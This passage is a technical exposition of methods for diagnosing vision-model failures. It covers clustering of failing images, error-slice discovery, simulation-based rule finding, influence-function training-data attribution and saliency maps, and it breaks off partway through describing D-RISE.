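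HUDD, a method by the group behind the child-seat example, shows how the clustering works. It uses only failing images and goes through the network one layer at a time. For each image, it calculates how relevant each neuron was to the wrong output, with a technique that can also produce saliency maps, and rescales the values to a common range. Each image becomes a list of numbers, and the distance between images a and b is

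d(a, b) = √ Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²,

where aᵢ is the rescaled relevance of neuron i for image a. Every image starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the pair of clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. To choose the number of clusters K, it calculates

W = (1/K) Σⱼ Iⱼ · nⱼ/n,

where Iⱼ is the average distance between pairs of images in cluster j, nⱼ is the number of images in that cluster and n is the total. W generally falls as K rises, so the algorithm looks for the "knee", the point after which further splitting gains little. HUDD does this for every layer and keeps the clusters from the layer with the smallest W.

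Suppose a network that estimates where a driver is looking fails on four images. Two show closed eyes and are 1 unit apart. Two show a face turned to the left and are 2 units apart. Every other pair is 10 units apart. With one cluster, W is the average of all six distances, about 7.2. With two clusters, it falls to (1 × ½ + 2 × ½)/2 = 0.75. If a single image counts as having no internal distance, W is 0.17 with three clusters and 0 with four. The knee is at two clusters. The calculation doesn't name the clusters, so an engineer looks at some images from each and labels them "closed eyes" and "face turned left".

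The same group's other method, SAFE, takes embeddings from a separate network trained on general photographs instead of using the failing network's internals. It compresses the embeddings into fewer dimensions and treats dense regions as clusters. Attaoui and colleagues compared 99 variants of the two methods on six networks, which handled tasks such as detecting drowsiness and predicting steering angles. The best was a SAFE variant. On average, 94.3% of the images in a cluster from the best variants shared one cause, and the clusters covered 96.7% of the causes, including some that affected fewer than 10% of the failing images. Natural errors may be harder to sort than the planted causes, which included poor lighting and a misconfigured camera.

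Clustering only failures can't show whether a feature is more common among failures than among successes. If 60 of 100 missed pedestrians wear dark coats, for example, the coats don't explain the misses if 60% of detected pedestrians wear them too. Domino (2022) and PlaneSpot (2023), two widely used methods, therefore cluster successes and failures together. Both fit a mixture model, which describes the data as a set of overlapping clouds, each with a centre, a spread and a weight. Every image belongs to each cloud with some probability.

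*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) describes how Domino and PlaneSpot differ. Domino clusters images by their embedding, their true label and the model's prediction together, so images that look alike can end up in different clusters if the model handles them differently. It returns the clusters in which predictions and labels disagree most. Its embeddings come from CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, which places a photograph close to text that describes it. PlaneSpot clusters images using the last hidden layer of the model being studied and that model's confidence. It ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, which favours clusters that are both large and error-prone.

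### What people conclude from a group of failing images

An engineer can't collect more images of a group known only as "cluster 7", so somebody has to describe the group in words. Johnson and colleagues tested whether people describe such groups correctly. They trained a network to report which objects appear in everyday photographs, without planting any errors. They then took 60 groups of images, 12 for each of five objects (airplane, train, giraffe, skis and broccoli). For each object, four groups came from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four from a baseline that picked failures at random.

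The 15 participants were computer-science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or computer vision or had worked in the field. Each saw 12 groups of images without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they saw the 20 most representative images, with red borders around the failures, and described where the model did badly. They also marked the images that fitted their description and rated how hard it had been to write. Three people described each group, which produced 180 hypotheses in total.

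The researchers then checked the hypotheses against other images of the same object. They used CLIP to find candidates that matched each description, inspected them by hand and kept up to 40. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of the object. They could not find 15 matching images for 44 hypotheses, which left 136.

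| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images fitting the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random failures | 35% | 8.8 |

Participants found the groups produced by Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random failures, but their descriptions of PlaneSpot's groups were wrong about half the time. For correctness, only the difference between Domino and random failures was statistically significant.

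Hypotheses about coherent groups were not much more likely to be correct. Across the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, the number of images that fitted a hypothesis had almost no correlation with whether it was correct (a coefficient of 0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, against 61% overall. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is because the algorithms search for groups with many errors, and so can select only the failures from a category on which the model does well. Suppose a dataset contains 200 photographs of giraffes with zebras and the model misses the giraffe in 20 of them. A group of those 20 would suggest that the model tends to miss giraffes when zebras are present, even though it succeeds on 90% of such photographs.

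People also disagreed about what they saw. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 groups from the two algorithms, including one that they all described as "broccoli on pizza". For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions differed.

The check was approximate because CLIP tends to retrieve clear, typical views. On the 100 photographs that best matched "a photo of broccoli", the model found the broccoli 88% of the time, compared with 58% for all broccoli images. The researchers therefore compared each hypothesis with a sample that CLIP had also chosen, and their main findings held when they selected images in other ways. Fifteen students are still a small group, and radiologists looking at scans might do better.

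Attaoui and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite their own earlier user study, in which analysts could identify the root cause from five random images per cluster. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Images of a driver's face vary little, so a closed eye stands out, whereas two holiday photographs of skis can differ in dozens of ways.

### Starting from the description

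*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the guessing by reversing the order of work. It starts with written hypotheses and then searches for objects that fit them. It also works with single objects instead of whole images. A street photograph may show ten bicycles, one of which the detector misses because a person is standing in front of it. Marking the whole photograph as a failure groups that bicycle with the nine the detector found.

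Some hypotheses come from a large language model, which receives a description of the task and lists situations likely to be difficult, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". For others, a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, captions regions of sampled images, and the language model turns attributes that recur in the captions into hypotheses.

The vision-language model then receives each object's location and a hypothesis, and has to answer yes or no. The method does not use the answer itself but the raw scores z behind the two words:

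c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

If bicycles behind people are difficult, errors should become more frequent as c rises. The software keeps objects with c above 0.5, sorts them by c, and moves a window along the list. Within each window, it fits a straight line to the errors as a function of c. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. In one run, it accepted "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" and rejected "very distant cars", for which the errors showed no consistent trend.

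This test addresses the zebra problem because it includes objects that the detector handled correctly. However, the steepest of many short lines can be steep by chance, and c measures how strongly the vision-language model favours "yes", not how much of a bicycle is hidden. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test. It gave almost the same F1 score (0.78 instead of 0.77), and this result stayed stable when they corrected for the number of hypotheses. Compared with setting a minimum error rate, the trend test improved F1 by a modest 3.7% on average.

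Three researchers built a benchmark of 42 error patterns, half for object detection and half for segmentation. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the patterns. The measure is precision at 10, the share of a slice's ten best-matching objects that belong to the true pattern. On detection, GH-ESD scored 0.73 and HiBug2, which searches through combinations of tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded", scored 0.63. Among the top five objects, the two methods scored nearly the same (0.78 and 0.77) when they used the same language model.

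GH-ESD also produced fewer descriptions, and more of them were relevant. Of its 102 hypotheses, 74% were relevant to a true pattern, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations. However, the same language model that helped write GH-ESD's hypotheses also judged their relevance, which may have favoured them. The benchmark is also cleaner than real data. Its makers replaced every prediction outside the defined patterns with the correct answer, so every remaining error belongs to a pattern.

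### Slices made of named concepts

GH-ESD's descriptions come from outside the model that failed. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that such descriptions can miss the real source of an error, and they take the vocabulary for their descriptions from the model itself. This requires a concept bottleneck model, a network with two parts. The first, an encoder, estimates the probability of each of k named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake" for photographs of birds. The second predicts the class from those k probabilities alone.

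CB-SLICE first looks for concepts that influence the wrong predictions. For a concept with predicted probability ĉ, it sets the value to 0 and then to 1 and measures how much the class prediction ŷ changes:

T = (1 − ĉ) · KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉ · KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ).

Here ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the predictions after each change, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The method averages T over the failing images of each class and keeps the highest-scoring concepts. It then fits a mixture model to the failing images, using the encoder's raw scores h for these concepts. An image's probability of belonging to slice j is

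P(j | h) = αⱼ N(h; μⱼ, Σⱼ) / Σₘ αₘ N(h; μₘ, Σₘ),

where αⱼ is the slice's weight and N is a bell-shaped density with centre μⱼ and spread Σⱼ. Two further terms in the training loss push images into the same slice if they share both the true concepts and the predicted ones. Finally, the method changes each concept again and sees which changes most affect an image's membership of its slice. Those concepts become the slice's keywords.

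Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known error groups. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds in the training images appear against water, and networks tend to fail on waterbirds photographed on land. The table gives precision at 10 and purity for models whose two parts they trained together. Purity is the share of a matched slice that belongs to the known group.

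| Dataset | CB-SLICE: precision at 10 | Domino: precision at 10 | CB-SLICE: purity | Domino: purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Such scores depend heavily on the setup. Zhang and colleagues list a precision of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds. Konforti and colleagues used different networks and drew a new validation set in which the link between bird and background still held, so the numbers from the two papers are not directly comparable.

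The individual findings are more instructive than the averages. One slice contained landbirds that the model had classified as waterbirds. Its keywords included a wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the images with that annotation show waterbirds. The model classified roughly 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so a water background alone was not enough to cause the error. In some other slices, the encoder predicted every keyword concept correctly but the second part of the model still chose the wrong class, typically because the combination was rare in training. An engineer given only the phrase "landbird on water" would not know which part of the model had failed or why.

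The method goes some way towards an internal explanation because it changes values inside the network. But T measures how much the prediction changes, not whether it becomes correct. It also weights each change by the network's estimate. If the network wrongly gives a concept a probability of 0.95, setting that concept to its true value of 0 counts for only 5% of the score. A more direct test would correct the suspected concept and check whether the error disappears.

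CB-SLICE also forms its slices from failures alone and ranks them by how compact they are and how consistently the model errs within them. Both criteria measure coherence, and participants in the human evaluation were often wrong about coherent groups, so the keywords still need to be checked against images that the model classified correctly. The method also depends on a complete and accurate set of concepts. It explains only the errors of concept bottleneck models, so an engineer with an ordinary detector would have to train one first.

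### Generating scenes from a program

All these methods depend on the images that someone happened to collect. If a dataset contains only eleven bicycles lying on the ground, an investigator can't learn much about how the model handles them. A simulator can produce as many of these bicycles as the investigator wants, and it also records the exact position, colour and lighting of everything in the image.

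Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, searched for the conditions in which a detector fails. They described driving scenes in SCENIC, a programming language in which a short program defines a range of scenes. One program places a car on a striped traffic island, 5 to 20 metres from the camera and at a random angle, at some time between 6:00 and 18:00. SCENIC draws random scenes that satisfy the program, and the video game Grand Theft Auto V turns them into images. The researchers used these images to test SqueezeDet, a detector they had trained on 10,000 other images from the game.

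For each of four situations, the researchers generated 950 images for finding rules and another 950 for testing them. An image counted as a success if the F1 score of its boxes exceeded 0.8. Two standard algorithms searched for rules that separated successes from failures. One builds a decision tree, which splits the scenes repeatedly by questions such as "is the car more than 11 metres away?". The other looks for conditions sufficient for a given outcome in scenes similar to a chosen example. They also tried adding information about the detector's internal activations, which gave them four ways of extracting rules.

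They tested the failure rules by writing each one into the SCENIC program and generating 500 new images. They tested the success rules on the 950 images they had set aside. The table compares the original programs with the best rule for each situation.

| Situation | Failures: original program | Failures: with failure rule | Correct: original program | Correct: with success rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
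| Car across a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% | 65.3% | 89.4% |
| One car partly hiding another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% | 72.3% | 82.3% |
| Three cars merging, with the sun ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% | 61.7% | 79.4% |
| One car cutting in, another over the centre line | 10.4% | 57.3% | 89.6% | 96.2% |

The rates rose because the rules selected harder or easier scenes, not because the detector changed. They are also the best results from four ways of extracting rules, so they somewhat overstate how well such rules usually work. In the traffic-island scenes, the other three failure rules reached rates of 67% to 73%, still about twice the original rate.

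According to the rule for the traffic island, the detector failed most often when the other car was a model called the Pranger, less than 8.84 metres away, and in a particular part of the road. It did well when the car was more than about 11 metres away. Few engineers would have begun by suspecting large, nearby cars. The rule for the fourth situation seems less likely to describe a general weakness, because it specifies the models of three cars and narrow ranges for the colours of two of them. It raised the failure rate on new images more than fivefold, so it captured something about the detector, but it covers a tiny part of the possible scenes.

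Testing the rule on newly simulated scenes gives the strongest check of a hypothesis among the methods described here, because those scenes did not exist when the algorithm found the rule. But it requires a simulator, and the simulated images may differ from real photographs in ways that affect the detector.

### From a correlated attribute to a scene cause

A slice can survive all these checks without its attribute being the cause of the errors. The miss rates by joint, the accuracy gaps in the human evaluation and GH-ESD's trend test all compare different images with one another. They estimate

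P(error | attribute present) − P(error | attribute absent),

and images with the attribute usually differ from the others in further respects. Suppose a detector misses 50% of pedestrians who are mostly hidden and 10% of those who are mostly visible, and the ankles make no difference of their own. If 80% of the people with hidden ankles are mostly hidden, the detector misses 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% of them. If only 20% of the people with visible ankles are mostly hidden, it misses 18% of those. The gap is 24 points, close to the gap that Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured for ankles, although the ankles contribute nothing.

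To show that an attribute of a scene causes a failure, an investigator has to change only that attribute. To test whether hidden ankles cause a detector to miss pedestrians, the investigator could take an image of a pedestrian the detector finds, cover the ankles with a plain patch, and then cover an equally large area of the chest instead. If the detector misses the person only when the patch covers the ankles, their visibility matters in that image. Repeating this for many pedestrians gives an average effect. The comparison needs the chest patch because a patch may itself confuse the detector, since its edges look unlike those of a real obstruction such as a parked car.

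Similarly, if the hypothesis about "broccoli on pizza" is correct, we know only that the model does worse on such photographs. The reason may be that the pieces are smaller or that cheese covers them. Moving the same piece of broccoli from a plate to a pizza, at the same size and in the same light, would distinguish these explanations.

Simulation makes such changes easy. In the traffic-island scene, an investigator could replace the Pranger with another car and keep its position, its colour and the time of day. Kim and colleagues instead restricted position, distance and model together, so their result shows that the combination is difficult but not whether all three conditions are necessary. Their random sampling still has an advantage over collected photographs, because if the program chooses a car's model independently of the weather and the position, neither can explain differences between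 models. Random sampling cannot separate attributes that the scene ties together. The success rule for the traffic island names only a map coordinate, which at that spot amounts to the distance between the cars, so the images cannot show whether the distance or the background at that part of the road made the difference.

A simulator can also vary things that the program does not specify. Grand Theft Auto V sometimes placed pedestrians near the camera although the SCENIC program contained none, and the detector often reported them as cars. The game did not record these pedestrians among the scene's attributes, so no rule could include them. Kim and colleagues suspect that the pedestrians weakened the results for the junction, where the best failure rule achieved the smallest improvement of the four.

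## Tracing an error to the training data

The training data often explains why a scene cause leads to an error. If a detector reports pedestrians close to the camera as cars, its training images may have contained few such pedestrians, or annotators may have mislabelled some of them. Training-data attribution methods estimate how much an output depended on particular training examples. In the earlier notation, where θ = T(D), they compare f(x; T(D)) with f(x; T(D without S)), which is what the model would have reported for the same image if developers had left out a set S of training examples and repeated the training.

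Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing each training example, because retraining once per example takes too much compute. They come from robust statistics, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) credits Koh and Liang (2017) with making them practical for deep learning.

### Estimating the effect of a removal

Suppose that training finds the weights θ̂ that minimise the total loss Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. We can remove example k gradually by subtracting a fraction ε of its loss:

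Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) − ε ℓₖ(θ).

At ε = 0 the example counts in full, and at ε = 1 it is gone. Let θ(ε) be the weights that minimise this expression. At a minimum the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, is zero:

Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ(ε)) − ε ∇ℓₖ(θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

dθ/dε = H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ̂),

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The influence function assumes that the weights keep moving at this initial rate all the way to ε = 1. If L is the loss on the test image, then removing example k changes it by approximately

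∇L(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ̂).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the training loss, ∇ℓₖ, measures how strongly example k still pulls on the weights at the end of training. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into the change in the weights when example k is removed. The weights change little in directions where the total loss curves steeply, because moving them would raise the loss on the other examples, and they change more where it is nearly flat. The gradient of the test loss, ∇L, measures how much this change affects the loss on the test image. A negative result means that removing example k would lower the test loss, so the example contributed to the error. Zhu and Cangelosi calculate the effect of giving an example more weight, which reverses the sign.

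For a network with 10 million weights, H has 100 trillion entries, which makes it far too large to invert directly. Practical methods therefore approximate the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient without writing out the matrix.

### An example with three data points

Suppose we fit the line y = wx by least squares to the points (1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The solution is w = Σxy / Σx² = 2/6 = 1/3. The model predicts 1/3 for a new input x = 1 whose correct output is 1. If we remove the third point and fit again, w = 2/2 = 1 and the error disappears.

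The influence estimate uses the loss ½(wx − y)². The gradient for the third point is x(wx − y) = 2(2/3 − 0) = 4/3, and the Hessian is Σx² = 6. The estimated shift is therefore (4/3)/6 = 0.222, which gives w = 0.556. This shift is in the right direction but is only a third of the true size.

The estimated shift of 0.222 is too small because the Hessian still includes the third point's curvature. That point supplies 4 of the 6 units, so removing it leaves only 2, and w shifts much further than estimated. The point's share of the curvature, h = 4/6 = 2/3, is called its leverage. Dividing the estimated shift by 1 − h gives 0.222/0.333 = 0.667, so w = 1, which is the exact answer.

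Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose this same correction. They replace H with the Hessian of the remaining examples, which for linear and logistic regression amounts to dividing by 1 − h. The result is exact here because the curvature of a squared error is the same everywhere. For other losses it is an approximation. To estimate the effect of removing a group, they add up the corrected effects of its members, and this brings back some error even in our example:

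| Points removed | Exact w | Influence estimate | Rescaled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0.556 | 1 |
| One of the two (1, 1) points | 0.2 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| Both (1, 1) points | 0 | 0.111 | 0.067 |

When two training points are identical, removing one has little effect on the model because the other still supports the same fit. Removing both has more than twice the effect of removing one. Driving datasets contain many near-duplicates, such as consecutive frames of one video, so an investigator who scores frames one at a time may find that no frame seems to matter, even though the whole clip does.

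Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the estimates of the ordinary and rescaled influence functions with actual retraining on five classification tasks, three with images, one with e-mails and one with sounds. For the images, they trained only a logistic regression on embeddings from an existing network, whose weights they kept fixed. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, chosen at random or because they resembled one another. The ordinary influence function typically underestimated the resulting changes in predictions and losses, while the rescaled one stayed close to the true values in nearly every case. The two differed most when there were few training examples relative to the number of weights. With 512 weights and 40,000 film reviews, their estimates were similar until the researchers reduced the number of reviews. With 2,048 weights and 1,800 photographs of dogs and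 fish, the ordinary estimate became accurate only when they added a strong penalty on large weights.

### Why the estimates are less secure for deep networks

Logistic regression with such a penalty has a single best set of weights, and training finds it. Training a deep network could settle on many different sets of weights, and developers usually stop it before it reaches any of them. The Hessian can then have negative curvature in some directions, so the derivation no longer holds. The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature and add a small constant to its diagonal. This makes the calculation stable but changes what it estimates.

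In an early test, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining and found that the estimates' accuracy varied with the network's architecture, depth and width and with the regularisation used in training. According to *IMU* (2025), a paper on removing the effects of data from trained models, they concluded that the estimates are often brittle and unreliable. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still recommends influence functions for diagnosing misclassified images, but warns that the approximation can fail when retraining would move the weights far from their current values.

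Randomness in training also makes errors hard to trace, because the initial weights and the order of the data differ between runs. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the positions of two images of the same class. One image received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Influence functions and two other popular methods, TRAK and TracIn, all selected different examples as important when the researchers shuffled the data.

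Averaging over many runs does not fully solve this. Panda and colleagues imagine one example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and another whose removal raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The average gains are equal, but a developer who retrains once should remove the first, and one who trains many models and keeps the best should remove the second. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore define influence as a change in the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. In a small regression task, they found an example whose removal barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. They also derived influence functions as a limiting case of this approach, without assuming a single best set of weights. This may explain why influence functions often work in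 deep networks despite their original assumptions.

An investigator therefore has to decide whether the question is about the model that failed or the next model trained on the same data. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains that conventional attribution predicts how a freshly initialised model would behave on average. Fixing the initial weights and the order of the data removes the randomness, so the result applies to one particular model. An investigator needs that result to explain why a particular release missed a pedestrian, while the average is more useful to a developer who plans to retrain.

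Influence estimates for a single model have improved considerably. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact influence function by working backwards through every training step, and reports near-exact predictions of how outputs change with the training data. The training procedure must be smooth enough to differentiate, and according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), each prediction requires a separate backward pass through the whole run. That may be acceptable for investigating one fatal crash but not ten thousand missed pedestrians, and the 2026 paper looks for an estimate that needs less computation and covers many predictions at once.

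Other methods that follow the training run make further approximations, which can make them much less accurate. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined a simpler removal, in which an example is missing from just one training step. It found that existing formulas assumed plain gradient descent, although developers usually train with a more complicated procedure called AdamW. Correcting this mismatch improved the estimates in every setting tested. For a small image network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects rose from 0.12 to 0.51 when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 0.0001. The corrected method reached 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001, but only 0.09 at 0.001. Each step adds a small error, larger steps add larger errors, and these accumulate until the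 end of training. An investigator cannot change the learning rate used to train a finished model, so the reliability of the attribution depends on decisions that developers made for other reasons.

### Which counterfactual an estimate refers to

Two methods can also give different results because they estimate different quantities. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists three choices behind every influence score: the behaviour to explain, the change to the training example, and the training that follows the change. The behaviour might be the loss on the test image, the raw score of the correct class (its logit), or the margin by which that score exceeds the highest score of any other class. The change might be to remove the example or to give it more weight. Afterwards, the model might take one more training step or train again to the end.

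To show that these choices matter even without approximation error, the researchers used logistic regression on pictures of clothing, where they could compute the counterfactuals accurately. They varied one choice at a time and compared the resulting rankings of 1,000 training examples using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Agreement |
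|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and margin | 0.75 |
| Behaviour | Loss and score of the correct class | 0.41 |
| Change to the example | Removal and a large extra weight | 0.77 |
| Training afterwards | One step and five steps | 0.96 |
| Training afterwards | One step and the influence function's re-optimisation | 0.04 |

In a small network trained on photographs, the ranking of training examples by the effect of removing them was almost unrelated to the ranking by the effect of giving them extra weight, with agreement between −0.05 and 0.06. Much of the disagreement that earlier researchers attributed to poor approximation may therefore have come from comparing different quantities.

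The behaviour chosen for tracing a perception error should match the error. If a network labels a sheep as a dog, the behaviour should be the margin between the two scores, since a training example that raises both equally doesn't change the label. If a detector misses a pedestrian, the behaviour should be whether the pedestrian's score crosses the reporting threshold. The usual choice, the loss on the image, may change without affecting either.

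### Locating the influential part of a training image

A whole training image is a coarse answer, because it may contain a dog, a sheep, a fence and a field. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, narrow it down to a region. They first measure how similar the training image and the test image are in their effect on the weights, using the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

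s = cos(∇L(test image), ∇ℓ(training image)).

A small training step on the training image should reduce the error on the test image if s is positive and increase it if s is negative. Calculating how sensitive s is to each pixel of the training image then gives a saliency map, which marks the most influential regions of the training image rather than of the image the network got wrong.

In one case, a network classified a sheep as a dog. The two most harmful training images were a photograph of a dalmatian, which looks somewhat like the sheep, and a photograph of a dog and a sheep together. The map highlighted the dog in the second photograph. An investigator who saw only the list of images might have blamed the sheep in that photograph or suspected a wrong label.

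Bacha and George also planted an error. They added a red square to the corner of the training images with sheep, then trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. The network often classified sheep without the square as cows. A conventional saliency map of such a test image highlighted the sheep, since there was no square to highlight, but the maps of the training images highlighted the square. Looking at the training data therefore has an advantage when an error comes from the absence of a cue, although the researchers knew which cue they had planted, and a cue that nobody suspects is harder to recognise.

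Their quantitative test supports the maps within limits. For pairs of photographs, they kept only the pixels that the map ranked highest and replaced the others with an average colour. They then took one further training step on the altered photograph and measured the loss on the test image. On average, the loss fell by 0.078 when they kept the top 20% of pixels and rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. But they chose photographs that should help, from a set that the network had not trained on, so they tested what a new helpful image would teach the network, not what a harmful old one had taught it. They also took only a single step, and Li and colleagues found that one-step rankings can be almost unrelated to rankings based on re-optimisation. Retraining without the dalmatian photograph, or with the dog masked out of the other photograph, would show whether the sheep error depended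 on them.

### Influential examples and the rule a network learned

If retraining without the examples that an attribution identifies removes an error, we know that those examples contributed to it, but not what the network learned from them. The two invented detectors that failed at dusk could have learned different rules from the same images. Suppose annotators had overlooked the pedestrians in 200 dusk images, all with a street lamp on. One training run could produce detector A, which depends on contrast, and another could produce detector B, which depends on glare. A perfect attribution would identify the same 200 images for both detectors. We could not tell from these images which rule each detector had learned, because low contrast and glare always occur together in them.

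Marking regions would help if the map for B highlighted the lamp and the map for A did not. But a marked region does not identify the rule the network uses. The network in the sheep experiment may have responded to the colour red, to a sharp-edged square or to anything unusual in that corner, and a map that marks the square is consistent with all three. An investigator could tell these explanations apart by adding a blue square, a red circle or a red square in another corner to new images. Attribution makes this experiment much easier to design because it suggests what to vary.

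### Wrong labels and missing examples

For some errors, an engineer does not need to know what rule the network learned. If annotators labelled a car as a truck, a person can see the mistake by looking at the picture, so attribution only has to put the mislabelled pictures near the top of the list. As an extreme case, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled test image to the training set, such as an automobile labelled "truck", and estimated how removing it would change the model's output for that image. The ordinary influence function tended to underestimate the change, while the rescaled version came much closer.

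Li and colleagues tested whether finding and removing harmful training images improves an image classifier. They trained the classifier on 45,000 photographs, 20% of which had wrong labels, and kept 5,000 photographs with verified labels as a reference. They then ranked the training images by how much each seemed to harm performance on the verified ones. One ranking method was TracIn, which compares gradients at several points during training. When the researchers measured harm by the score of the correct class, 83% of the tenth that TracIn ranked worst had wrong labels, compared with 54% when they measured it by the loss. Removing that tenth and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.20 percentage points with the score and 1.06 with the loss, while removing a random tenth lowered it.

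The better ranking caught about 3,700 of the roughly 9,000 wrong labels and also discarded some 760 correctly labelled photographs, which a person checking the list could have kept. Because the ranking used performance on all the verified images, the experiment is good evidence that the method can clean a dataset but weaker evidence that it can trace a particular mistake. When Bacha and George tried influence functions, the highest-ranked images were often mislabelled or unusual ones that appeared on the lists for many test images. Such images are useful to someone looking for bad labels but not to someone who wants to know why the model mistook this sheep for a dog.

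The same approach extends to other kinds of faulty example. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) uses influence functions to trace robots' successes and failures to the human demonstrations they learned from, so that engineers can decide which demonstrations to keep.

However, an example can be harmful without being faulty. The dalmatian was correctly labelled as a dog, and deleting it might make the network worse at recognising dalmatians. The underlying problem may have been a shortage of sheep in the training set like the one in the test image, in which case the error came from missing data rather than from any particular example.

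Attribution can only score examples that are in the training set, so it cannot trace an error to a missing one. A small model that Bacha and George use to illustrate their method shows this. The correct rule is y = x₁ + x₂, but x₂ is 0 in every training example except one. That example is the only source of information about x₂, and attribution correctly gives it all the credit for a prediction at (0, 1). If we delete it from the dataset, the model predicts 0 at (0, 1) instead of 1. The influence of every remaining example on this error is exactly zero, because none of them affects the weight for x₂.

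In a real network the scores are rarely all zero, so the software still produces a ranked list. If a kind of pedestrian is missing from the training data, the list will tend to contain the images the network treats as most similar, and an engineer could easily mistake these for the cause of the error. Influence functions can also estimate the effect of adding an example, using the same formula with the sign reversed, but someone first has to suspect what is missing and supply a candidate example.

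If Uber's training data had been available after the Tempe crash, investigators would have done better to start by counting the people pushing bicycles in it than by ranking its labelled vehicles by their influence on the label "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds before impact. If the data contained nobody pushing a bicycle, the ranking would not have revealed that gap. If the count found few or none, investigators could have retrained the model with more such people and replayed the recording to test whether their absence was a cause of the error.

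## Maps of the image regions a decision depends on

Investigators who cannot obtain the training data can still study the failing image if they can run the model. A saliency map marks the regions of an image that the output is most sensitive to, usually on a colour scale from blue to red. It is closer to identifying a cause in the scene than to explaining the model's internal workings, because it describes how the output responds to changes in the input.

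### Gradients and masks

There are two main ways to compute a map. A gradient map requires the model's weights. If F(x) is the score for "pedestrian" and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the map shows |∂F/∂xᵢ|, which is how fast the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. A masking method hides part of the image, runs the model again and records how far the score falls, so it requires only inputs and outputs.

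Gradient maps and occlusion maps can both overlook evidence that appears twice. Suppose a detector recognises backpacks by their straps, and its score is min(1, a + b), where a and b measure how visible the two straps are, from 0 to 1. With both straps fully visible, the score is 1. A slight change to either strap leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero. Hiding one strap also leaves it at 1, but hiding both reduces it to 0.

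*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes this saturation as a known weakness of plain gradients. The integrated gradients method reduces it by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. In the example, the score rises until both straps are half visible and then stays at 1, so each strap receives a value of 0.5. Random masks also reduce the problem. If each strap is hidden half the time, the score is always 1 when the left strap is visible and averages 0.5 when it is hidden.

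Two other gradient methods are meant to produce cleaner maps. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative gradients during the backward pass.

### A map for one detection

A classifier gives one score per class, so it is easy to measure how much a mask changes the result. A detector returns many candidate boxes, and hiding part of the image can shift a box, change its class or make it disappear. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, deal with this by comparing each result with a target, the box and class that the investigator wants to explain. Their method, D-RISE, has five steps:

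1. Generate random masks. Each mask begins as a coarse grid, usually 16 × 16, in which every cell is visible with probability 0.5. The software stretches the grid over the image with soft edges and shifts it by a random amount.
2. Apply each mask to the image and run the detector on the result.
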